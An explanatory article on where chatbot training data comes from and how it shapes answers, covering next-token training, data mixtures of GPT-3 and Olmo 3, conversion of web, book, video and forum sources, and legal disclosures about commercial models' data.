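# Training data sources for chatbots and their effect on output quality

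## How training text turns into a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Its answers come from a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters batch by batch so that the network predicts the text better. Most of the corpus is web pages and code, and the rest includes books, academic papers, forum comments and transcripts. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings of answers. The corpus and this smaller set make up the training data, which gives the chatbot its knowledge of the world, its habits of phrasing, and many of its errors and prejudices.

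### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, called the context, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. To produce text, the program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once "Charles" has been added to the context, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

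Nobody has to mark the right answers for this kind of training, because the right answer is whichever token came next in the text. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The training loss is the average penalty over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is 0 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 1, 0.693 for one at 0.5 and 4.6 for one at 0.01. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

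Suppose "the nurse said that" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by "she" 70 times and "he" 30 times. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. An even split gives a loss of 0.693. Overstating the majority, with 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.765, and a model that gave "he" zero probability would have an infinite loss. No split has a lower loss than 0.7 and 0.3, so training moves the model towards the proportions in the text, whatever they are. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage for this reason. A model reaches a low loss only if it gives some probability to as much of the text as possible, including rare cases.

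A chatbot's answers can be more skewed than its corpus even when training works as intended, because the program still has to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) describe the options. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token, so if the model matches the corpus and gives "she" a 70% probability for the nurse, the nurse is "she" in 100 answers out of 100. In sampling, the program draws at random according to the probabilities, and "he" comes up about 30 times. A setting called temperature allows results between these two. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "she" comes up about 84% of the time.

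### Why a model is more than a table of counts

The nurse example makes a language model look like a table of counts, and early models were close to that. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, these models predicted each word from the previous word or handful of words, whereas current models use contexts thousands of words long. Counting doesn't work for contexts that long. Beam is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) from the company Reflection, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists its vocabulary as 151,936 tokens. That allows 3.5 quadrillion different three-token sequences, nearly 150 times the number of tokens in Beam's pretraining run. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but even in sensible text, hardly any context of a few sentences has occurred before, so there are no counts to base a prediction on.

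The network can process unfamiliar text because similar contexts have similar effects inside it, so what it learns from one phrase carries over to others. In examples from Jurafsky and Martin, a model can learn from a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that all three are flowers. It can also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences like "The professor said that he", and the association then affects how it continues sentences that nobody has written before. Context can also outweigh the overall average. If an earlier sentence gives the nurse's name as David, "he" becomes much more likely than "she", despite the average of 70 in 100.

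A language model can't generalise to facts that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should invent dates for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the corpus contains no errors. Cleaning up the training text can therefore remove some falsehoods from a model's answers but not others.

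### Pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used 32 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. Such totals can include repeats. Beam's corpus held 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and Reflection went through the code 2.3 times on average but made only 0.7 of a pass through the multilingual web text. A model therefore learns the proportions of its data mixture, the shares in which its developers sample their sources, which can differ a good deal from those of the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has had little practice at holding a helpful conversation and may well follow a question with more questions.

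Midtraining has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the final training, usually one that mixes more specialised text, such as code and mathematics, into general text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case from a family of models whose training data they published in full. They midtrained on 100 billion tokens that combined their best pretraining text with mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning before the final training began. A further stage trained the models to handle long documents. Later training of this sort can weaken abilities a model learned earlier. Reflection often saw Beam improve on long documents while its other scores fell, and settled on a mix with 35% of the text from earlier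 stages.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chatbot. In its simplest form, it is more next-token prediction, but on example conversations. In the model card for DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) describes question-and-answer pairs that its researchers produce, a small part of which may be based on what users typed. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for two small open models, SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and fine-tuning accounts for less than 1% of the total in both.

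| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (2026) | 23.8 trillion | 0.95 trillion | over 100 million scored attempts at tasks |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 0.15 trillion | 45 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion tokens |

Beam's last entry is in different units because much of fine-tuning no longer trains the model to predict the next token of a text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model is no longer rewarded for matching the proportions in a text. During Beam's main reinforcement learning run, the average loss on the tokens of the model's own final answers fell from 0.25 to 0.06, so the typical token's probability rose from about 78% to about 94%. The loss rose slightly on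 the reasoning that the model writes before an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models have fairly accurate probabilities after pretraining, because the loss rewards accuracy, and that later training can undo this. The 70-to-30 split in the nurse example therefore describes a base model fairly well, but later training can change it in a finished chatbot.

### What "output quality" can mean

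A good answer is factually correct and soundly reasoned, suits the reader in style, treats groups of people alike, and avoids helping someone do harm. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Ettinger and colleagues compared a reasoning model from their Olmo 3 family with an older Olmo model of the same size. The newer model scored higher on MATH, a set of mathematics problems (96.2 versus 49.2), but lower on PopQA, which tests recall of facts (30.9 versus 37.2). Whether the newer training data gave better answers therefore depends on the test.

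MATH and PopQA are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks work best for measuring correctness and reasoning, where a right answer exists, but even there the scoring rule can distort the results. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Safety tests need to measure responses to both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless. In Reflection's own tests, Beam turns down or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. For style, researchers mostly rely on human or machine judges, and for fairness they often compare answers to prompts that differ only in a name or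 a pronoun.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is effectively choosing among, which in the nurse example is 1.84 for the 0.7-and-0.3 model and 2 for the even guess. A lower perplexity means only that the model is better at predicting the particular text on which researchers measure it, so a model with a very low perplexity on a forum full of medical myths has learned those myths well.

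Developers still rely on loss because it responds to small changes in the data long before benchmarks do. Small models, which many experiments on training data use, often score no better than chance on hard tests. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability a small model assigns to the written correct answer, per byte of text. Reflection judged changes to Beam's data mixture by the loss on text held back from training. It converted each gain into the computing power saved, treated anything under 5% as noise, and checked that benchmark scores did not fall. A lower loss in a small model is still weaker evidence about a chatbot's answers than a higher score on a relevant test.

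### Learned text and fetched text

Some of the information in a chatbot's answers was never in its training data. Many systems use retrieval, which means they search for web pages in response to a question and put the text into the model's context without changing its parameters. The best-known case of confusing retrieved text with training data dates from May 2024, when Google began to show AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results. One of them recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. 404 Media traced the tip to a Reddit comment posted 11 years earlier, and presented it as what Google was getting for the $60 million a year it pays Reddit.

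According to *AI Overviews*, Google's reply to its critics, the summaries draw on top search results and are "not simply generating an output based on training data". The glue came from a forum page that the search had found, rather than from training on forum jokes. Fortune (2024) quoted another summary that praised the minerals in rocks as food. Google traced a similar answer about eating rocks, a question that almost no serious page discusses, to a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished.

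Later evidence supports Google's claim that the web pages were to blame, though Google had an interest in saying so. 9to5Google found AI Overviews still recommending glue, now based on news articles about the original error. A model already in service could hardly have learned from coverage of its own mistake. Google's fix is also consistent with its account, because limiting satire and user-written posts as sources for the summaries changes what the system fetches but doesn't change the model. Removing an association that a model has learned usually takes more training, since the association is stored in the model's parameters.

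### How researchers connect answers to data

Outsiders can rarely find out which text a chatbot learned an answer from. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of downloadable models. Developers gave enough detail to meet the audit's standard on the size of the pretraining data for 37 releases, but on the mix of subject areas for only three and the mix of languages for only two.

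Researchers use four main methods to study how training data affects a chatbot's answers. Some read developers' documents and, where a corpus is public, examine the text itself to establish what a model could have learned from it. Others train several models that differ only in their data and compare the results. This is the most direct test of cause and effect, but its cost keeps most of the models far smaller than commercial ones. For larger models with open corpora, researchers can count how often words or facts occur in the text and check whether the model's answers follow the counts, although some third feature of the text may explain both. When the corpus is secret, they can do little more than ask the chatbot questions and study its replies. Such studies capture what users see, but a biased or mistaken reply may come from pretraining, fine-tuning or a web page the chatbot has just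 retrieved.

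## What open training collections contain

When developers publish a training corpus, anyone can count what is in it. Few developers do this, but enough public collections have appeared since 2015 to show how what these collections contain has changed. Nearly all the later ones draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has been building since 2008.

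### From novels to the web

OpenAI trained its first GPT model, in 2018, only on BookCorpus, a set of about 7,000 self-published books, mostly fiction. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had downloaded the books from the website Smashwords.

Google researchers built C4 in 2019 from one month of Common Crawl, with no separate book collection. They cleaned the text with simple rules, such as keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropping every page that contained a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually belong to program code. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) classes C4 as pure web text without code or mathematics. Developers have since chosen to include code, and the first-stage mixture of the small open model SmolLM3 is 15% code and mathematics.

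The volunteer research group EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020, aiming for variety. The 886 GB collection had 22 parts, including filtered web pages, medical papers, court opinions, patents, GitHub code and YouTube subtitles. One part, Books3, held nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, and authors have since sued several AI companies over it. EleutherAI trained its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on the Pile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) places that model among the early landmarks of open language models.

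### How often a model reads each source

A list of sources gives only half the picture, because developers don't sample them evenly. OpenAI has never released the corpus of GPT-3, but its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists five sources with their sizes and their shares of the training text. From these figures anyone can work out how many times the model went through each source:

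times read = share of the mixture × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

GPT-3's training run covered 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia supplied 3% of them, or 9 billion. The Wikipedia text was only 3 billion tokens long, so training went through it about three times.

| GPT-3 source | Size in tokens | Share | Times read, from the formula | Times read, as OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
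| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101%, and rounding can explain most of the gaps between the last two columns, though not the one for WebText2. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from the sources it trusted, including WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The model trained on a sentence from Wikipedia about seven times as often as on one from Common Crawl, and it used less than half of the filtered web text. Books2 is an exception to this pattern, and OpenAI has not said what was in either book collection or why it sampled Books2 so lightly.

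Developers can also sample each source in proportion to its size, so that the model goes through all of them at the same rate. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mixture of this kind, with about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. If OpenAI had done this with GPT-3, the model would have gone through every source 0.6 times, and Wikipedia's share would have been 0.6% instead of 3%.

### The pretraining sources of Olmo 3

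Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025 and updated in December, is a fully open model, meaning its developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. It is a good main example because Ettinger and colleagues list how much text they had from each source and how much of it they used, although it is no longer the newest or strongest fully open model. The last column is calculated the same way as for GPT-3.

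| Olmo 3 source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
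| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | |

Code and mathematics are now repeated during training, as Wikipedia was for GPT-3. Olmo 3 was trained on less than one full pass of Wikipedia, and on fewer Wikipedia tokens than GPT-3 (2.5 billion against 9 billion), although its corpus was about 20 times as large. The table has no row for books, forums or video transcripts, which reach the model mainly as part of the web pages. In one cleaned web corpus, comments made up 8.3% of the text, transcripts 2.5% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Olmo 3's web pages are almost entirely in English because Ettinger and colleagues removed those in other languages.

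The 0.55 for web pages is an average across pages that were treated very differently. The developers used a small classifier to score each page for quality, then discarded the worst pages and repeated the best. In an example they give, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Most of the classifier's examples of good text were chatbot conversations, written instructions with answers, and posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means roughly that a page resembles a helpful explanation, and is only weak evidence that the page is true.

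Ettinger and colleagues set the shares by training many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mixture, and testing them all. They fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the shares, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, since the gains from further repeats shrink quickly. For the web pages, this procedure greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Models with a billion parameters trained on the resulting mixture did better on average than those trained on the natural proportions, but worse on 13 of 54 tests. The best mixture changed when the developers swapped in tests that emphasised coding or question answering, so the contents of a corpus depend partly on which tests its makers choose.

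Small differences between published shares may not reflect real differences in content, because token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) counts nearly the same text again with a different tokenizer and gets 6.35 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. The count for academic PDFs hardly changes, but code grows from 409 billion tokens to 521 billion, raising its share of the total from 6.9% to 8.2%.

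### The midtraining mix

After pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens with a very different mix of sources. The table groups these 24 sources by type.

| Type of text | Billions of tokens | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | high-scoring Common Crawl pages, science-heavy sites |
| Code | 20.0 | GitHub files, Python programs that a model had rewritten |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | artificial problems and solutions, rewritten web lessons |
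| Questions and answers | 13.9 | quiz questions based on Reddit, Wikipedia and web pages |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 | step-by-step solutions from other language models |
| Instructions | 6.1 | example requests with responses |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | the higher-scoring documents |

Ettinger and colleagues label 57.5% of this mix as synthetic, and language models wrote or rewrote most of that text. Some of it began as online conversation. For a set called Reddit-to-Flashcards, they picked out forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn each post and comment into a multiple-choice question, so a Reddit comment can influence a model even if its original wording is not in the training data.

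They tested candidate sources in short training runs of about 10 billion tokens, typically half new material and half web text, and compared the results with a run on web text alone. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 3 points. A collection from the chipmaker Nvidia contains several kinds of synthetic text based on web pages, such as question-and-answer pairs, summaries of the knowledge on a page and lists of facts. The question-and-answer pairs helped, but all the other kinds did worse than ordinary web pages. Readers could not have predicted this from a description of the collection, nor can they tell from a table of sources what a model learned from them.

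### A corpus of openly licensed text

Most of the text in these collections is under copyright, and complaints from rights holders have led to takedowns of the Pile. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model developers could train without such text. They gathered 8 TB of text from 30 sources that are in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, code, textbooks, wikis, old books and YouTube videos.

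The licence rule limits the books mostly to those from before 1929, whose American copyright had run out. It also excludes almost all ordinary web pages, since few carry an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They left out some popular collections, including one of YouTube transcripts, because they couldn't be confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. They also avoided text written by language models.

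The researchers then filtered and reweighted the collection and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models of the same size trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. This is good evidence that a developer can do without most copyrighted text and still match the quality of 2023 models. It is unclear whether the same is true for today's chatbots, which may be trained on ten times as much text.

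Models trained on the Common Pile did substantially better than models trained on Common Corpus, another open collection. Size alone can't account for the difference, since the two are nearly the same size (7.6 TB and 7.4 TB in the paper's comparison). Common Corpus covers more languages and has much less English, which may be part of the reason.

### How web pages, books, videos and forums become text

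A language model can train only on sequences of tokens, so almost every source must first be converted into one. Each conversion loses some information and introduces errors, which the model learns to predict along with the rest of the data.

**Web pages.** A web page's code mixes its text with menus, advertisements and scripts. An extraction program is meant to keep only the text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering out spam, adult sites, and documents that were not in English, had unusual lengths, or contained excessive symbols or repetition left 38.8 billion.

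The next step was deduplication. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, often because Common Crawl had visited the same page repeatedly. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under two site headers, reduced the total to 9.8 billion. The last step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which cut 14% of the text. About one in 26 of the original documents remained.

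When text is extracted from web pages, typical leftovers are cookie notices, menu items and "read more" links in the middle of an article. Extraction can also lose content that matters. It often wrecks formulas, which is why Olmo 3's pages about mathematics come from a separate collection whose makers reprocessed them to preserve the notation.

**Books and PDFs.** A scanned book is a series of pictures, so a character recognition program has to convert it to text. Older programs read "rn" as "m", leave words broken at the ends of lines, drop page headers into the middle of sentences and run neighbouring columns together. Old typefaces and stained paper make these errors worse, so public-domain books are affected more than recent ones. Project Gutenberg, one of the sources of the Common Pile, is cleaner because volunteers proofread its books.

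Ai2 extracted the text of Olmo 3's PDFs with its own program, olmOCR, which uses a language model to transcribe an image of each page. Such models rarely misspell a word, but they can skip a paragraph or write a plausible one that isn't on the page, and checking for garbled words won't catch these errors. Where olmOCR failed, Ai2 used a simpler program, and it discarded any document that needed the simpler program for more than one page in 250. It also used language models to find private information and discarded documents such as bank statements. After all the filters, 108 million of the 238 million PDFs remained.

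**Videos.** The Pile includes subtitles that people wrote for YouTube videos. Kandpal and colleagues instead used OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper to transcribe 1.1 million openly licensed videos from over 2,000 hand-picked channels. The videos last more than 470,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, that is about 4 billion words, roughly a thousandth of the length of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture.

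Speech recognition tends to get names, technical terms and similar-sounding words wrong. Whisper sometimes inserts phrases that nobody said during silence or music. Even a perfect transcript usually leaves out who is speaking, so an interview can read as if one person said everything. Remarks such as "look at this one" also lose their meaning without the picture.

Forum threads branch, so developers have to flatten them. One option is to join each thread into a single document. The Common Pile does this with Stack Exchange, placing each question first and its answers after it in the order the site displays them. This suits next-token prediction because the model learns that an answer follows a question. Joining messages works less well for the collection's chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, where several conversations often go on at once and a line may be unrelated to the one before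 it.

Developers can split a discussion thread into pairs of a post and a reply, as in Reddit-to-Flashcards. Pairs are tidy, but a reply can lose the earlier messages it depends on, and a sarcastic answer may look sincere without the rest of the thread. Votes, which could mark an answer as bad, are also lost unless the developers filter by them or include them in the text.

Wikis need less work because their pages use a markup language that programs can strip out automatically. When this causes damage, it is usually to tables and templates, which are small pieces of code that insert things like dates and measurements. If the converter ignores a template, the date or measurement will be missing from the sentence.

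### Newer open models, and the closed ones

The biggest of Olmo 3's several successors is the K2-Horizon family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3. The models came out in September 2026 without the promised training data, as Cornelißen pointed out the next day in *K2 Horizon* (2026). By November the developers listed 21.6 TB of the data as released.

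According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the developers' pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. Olmo 3's developers used most of their synthetic text in midtraining. The K2-Horizon developers distrusted small test models as a guide to data proportions, so they chose their mixture by predicting its scores at full scale. The chosen mixture relied heavily on web text.

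The Swiss Apertus models follow a recipe closer to Olmo 3's but cover far more languages, and their developers exclude pages whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, even if the opt-out came after the crawl. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the data proportions for each stage of additional pretraining. In the final stage before the models were trained to handle longer documents, general web text fell from 68% of the text data to 35%, while code and mathematics rose from 15% to 41%. Olmo 3's data mix changed in almost the same way during midtraining, to 27% web pages and 39% code and mathematics.

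Olmo 3's data is still in use, although the model has lost its lead. The chipmaker AMD's Instella-MoE scores slightly higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (73.2 against 72.0 for the finished reasoning models), and Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) say in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that they midtrained it on Olmo 3's mix. Ai2's latest models don't replace Olmo 3, and *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as small research models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

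None of this is direct evidence about the leading commercial chatbots. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those that are only open-weight. Islam and Zaman audited 27 releases that were only open-weight, and none met the standard on the mix of subject areas.

Outsiders can't reliably determine what is in an undisclosed training corpus by testing the model. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods of detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data. It used the older OLMo 2 models because their training corpus is public, so the results could be checked. The texts from inside and outside the corpus were matched for quality, date and vocabulary. Given one text of each kind, the best methods identified the one from the corpus about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

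## What is known about the data of commercial chatbots

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data, so the evidence comes from legally required summaries, court records, contracts and journalism. A company that admits in a legal filing to using a source almost certainly did use it, but it may also have used sources missing from the filing. Court records can prove that a company obtained particular books, though they seldom show how much of the text went into a given model. A licence proves only that a company had access to the material. Reports based on unnamed insiders sometimes contain information that isn't in any document, but outsiders can't check them.

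### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to describe the training data on their websites. The description must include whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developers bought or licensed it, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Developers must also give the sources or owners of their datasets and the amount of data, but a "high-level summary" with rough ranges is enough. The law sets no penalty of its own, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

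OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. It lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI puts the total at "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that some of the data may be under copyright, but it names no dataset, website, publisher or partner. It also says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date may refer only to systems the law covers.

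Meta has published answers that closely follow the law's questions but don't mention the law. It says only that whether any of its data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent "will depend upon, among other things, the nature of the specific data".

Anthropic's statement is the longest, but Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it reveals almost nothing new. The statement gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", whereas Anthropic's later European filing puts the text alone above 10 trillion. The statement describes public web data and data from third parties, but leaves out the printed books Anthropic scanned and the pirate libraries it downloaded. Google also posted a statement by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin expects other developers to model their statements on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so vague answers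 may become standard.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop the law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". There is something to this, since developers spend a lot of computing power on finding a good mixture. But the statements published so far contain little that a competitor could use.

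In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as reported in Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company appealed. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

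Even from a full disclosure under AB 2013, an author couldn't learn whether a particular book is in a training corpus. California legislators have considered requiring disclosure of that too. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), an OpenAI representative urged them not to, arguing that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders.

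### The European summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model. Developers fill in a form that the Commission published as *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Models that went on the European market from 2 August 2025 need a summary at once, and older ones have until August 2027, according to the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2025). Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

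The summaries are an improvement on what came before. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future complained that OpenAI and Google had offered only very brief descriptions in the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The table compares five summaries from 2026:

- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026)
- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5
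- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family
- Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark
- SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI

| Model | Large public datasets named | Websites crawled | Audio and video | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
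| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", government, document-sharing and community sites | over 1 million hours of each | examples of office work by professionals |
| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and mathematics sites | "Not applicable" | "acquired physical texts" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | sites from the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" | speech, sound effects, video clips | data from Google's own operations and staff |
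| Muse Spark | none | only a link to a page about Meta's crawlers | over 10 trillion tokens of audio, and as many of images and video | public Facebook and Instagram posts |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | none | X, educational, government and document-sharing sites | over 1 million hours of each | X posts, work sessions from the programming tool Cursor |

All five companies also train on some data from their users. OpenAI says it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and SpacexAI says it used Grok 4.3. It is therefore well established that the leading chatbots learn partly from text written by earlier ones, but not how much.

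The form offers three ranges for the amount of text, and all five models are in the highest, which is over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out that SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same range. Companies state on the form whether they used each kind of source but not in what proportion, so nobody can work out how many times these models were trained on Wikipedia, as is possible with GPT-3 and Olmo 3. A company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that trained mostly on licensed text.

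The companies caused some of the gaps themselves. The form calls for a list of the websites a developer drew on most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. None of the five companies names a site that it crawled, except SpacexAI, which mentions X, a site that belongs to the same group. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl but not which of its snapshots they used, so outsiders can't look up the pages. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin criticises both omissions in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It also found that no summary mentioned any source currently at issue in a lawsuit over AI training.

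Nobody audits the companies' answers, and some are missing or hard to interpret. A company that leaves a question about a source unanswered may still use that source. According to Maynard, Google answered only three of the six questions about kinds of sources, yet Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data and user data. OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected at least the oldest material.

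AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracks and grades the summaries. It has found 80 of them and lists 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. The five in the table get C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness, while the original summary for the open Apertus models gets A and A+. The poor grades are therefore due to how the companies filled in the form as well as to the form itself.

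A leaked spreadsheet comes closer than any filing to a list of the websites used in training Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes the spreadsheet, reportedly made by the data-labelling firm Surge AI, which lists sites that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune the model. The spreadsheet is evidence about the example answers used in fine-tuning, not about which sites were in the pretraining corpus.

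### Pirated and scanned books

Court records are the best evidence about books, because companies have to hand over internal documents and their employees testify under oath. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors, federal judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. At least five million came from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, the pirated part of the Pile.

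In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", as Johnston recounts. The company bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup's order describes how Anthropic then selected sets of books from its digital library for training, but it doesn't show how many of those books any current model was trained on. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, seven million copies would hold 700 billion tokens, or 7% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but many of the copies were duplicates.

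Alsup ruled that the law allowed Anthropic to train on books and to scan the copies it had bought, but not to build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The number of books it covers is a poor estimate of the number Anthropic downloaded, since authors could claim only for books with a timely US copyright registration. Claude apparently still learns from books, since the "acquired physical texts" in the Claude Opus 5 summary are presumably books like those Anthropic scanned.

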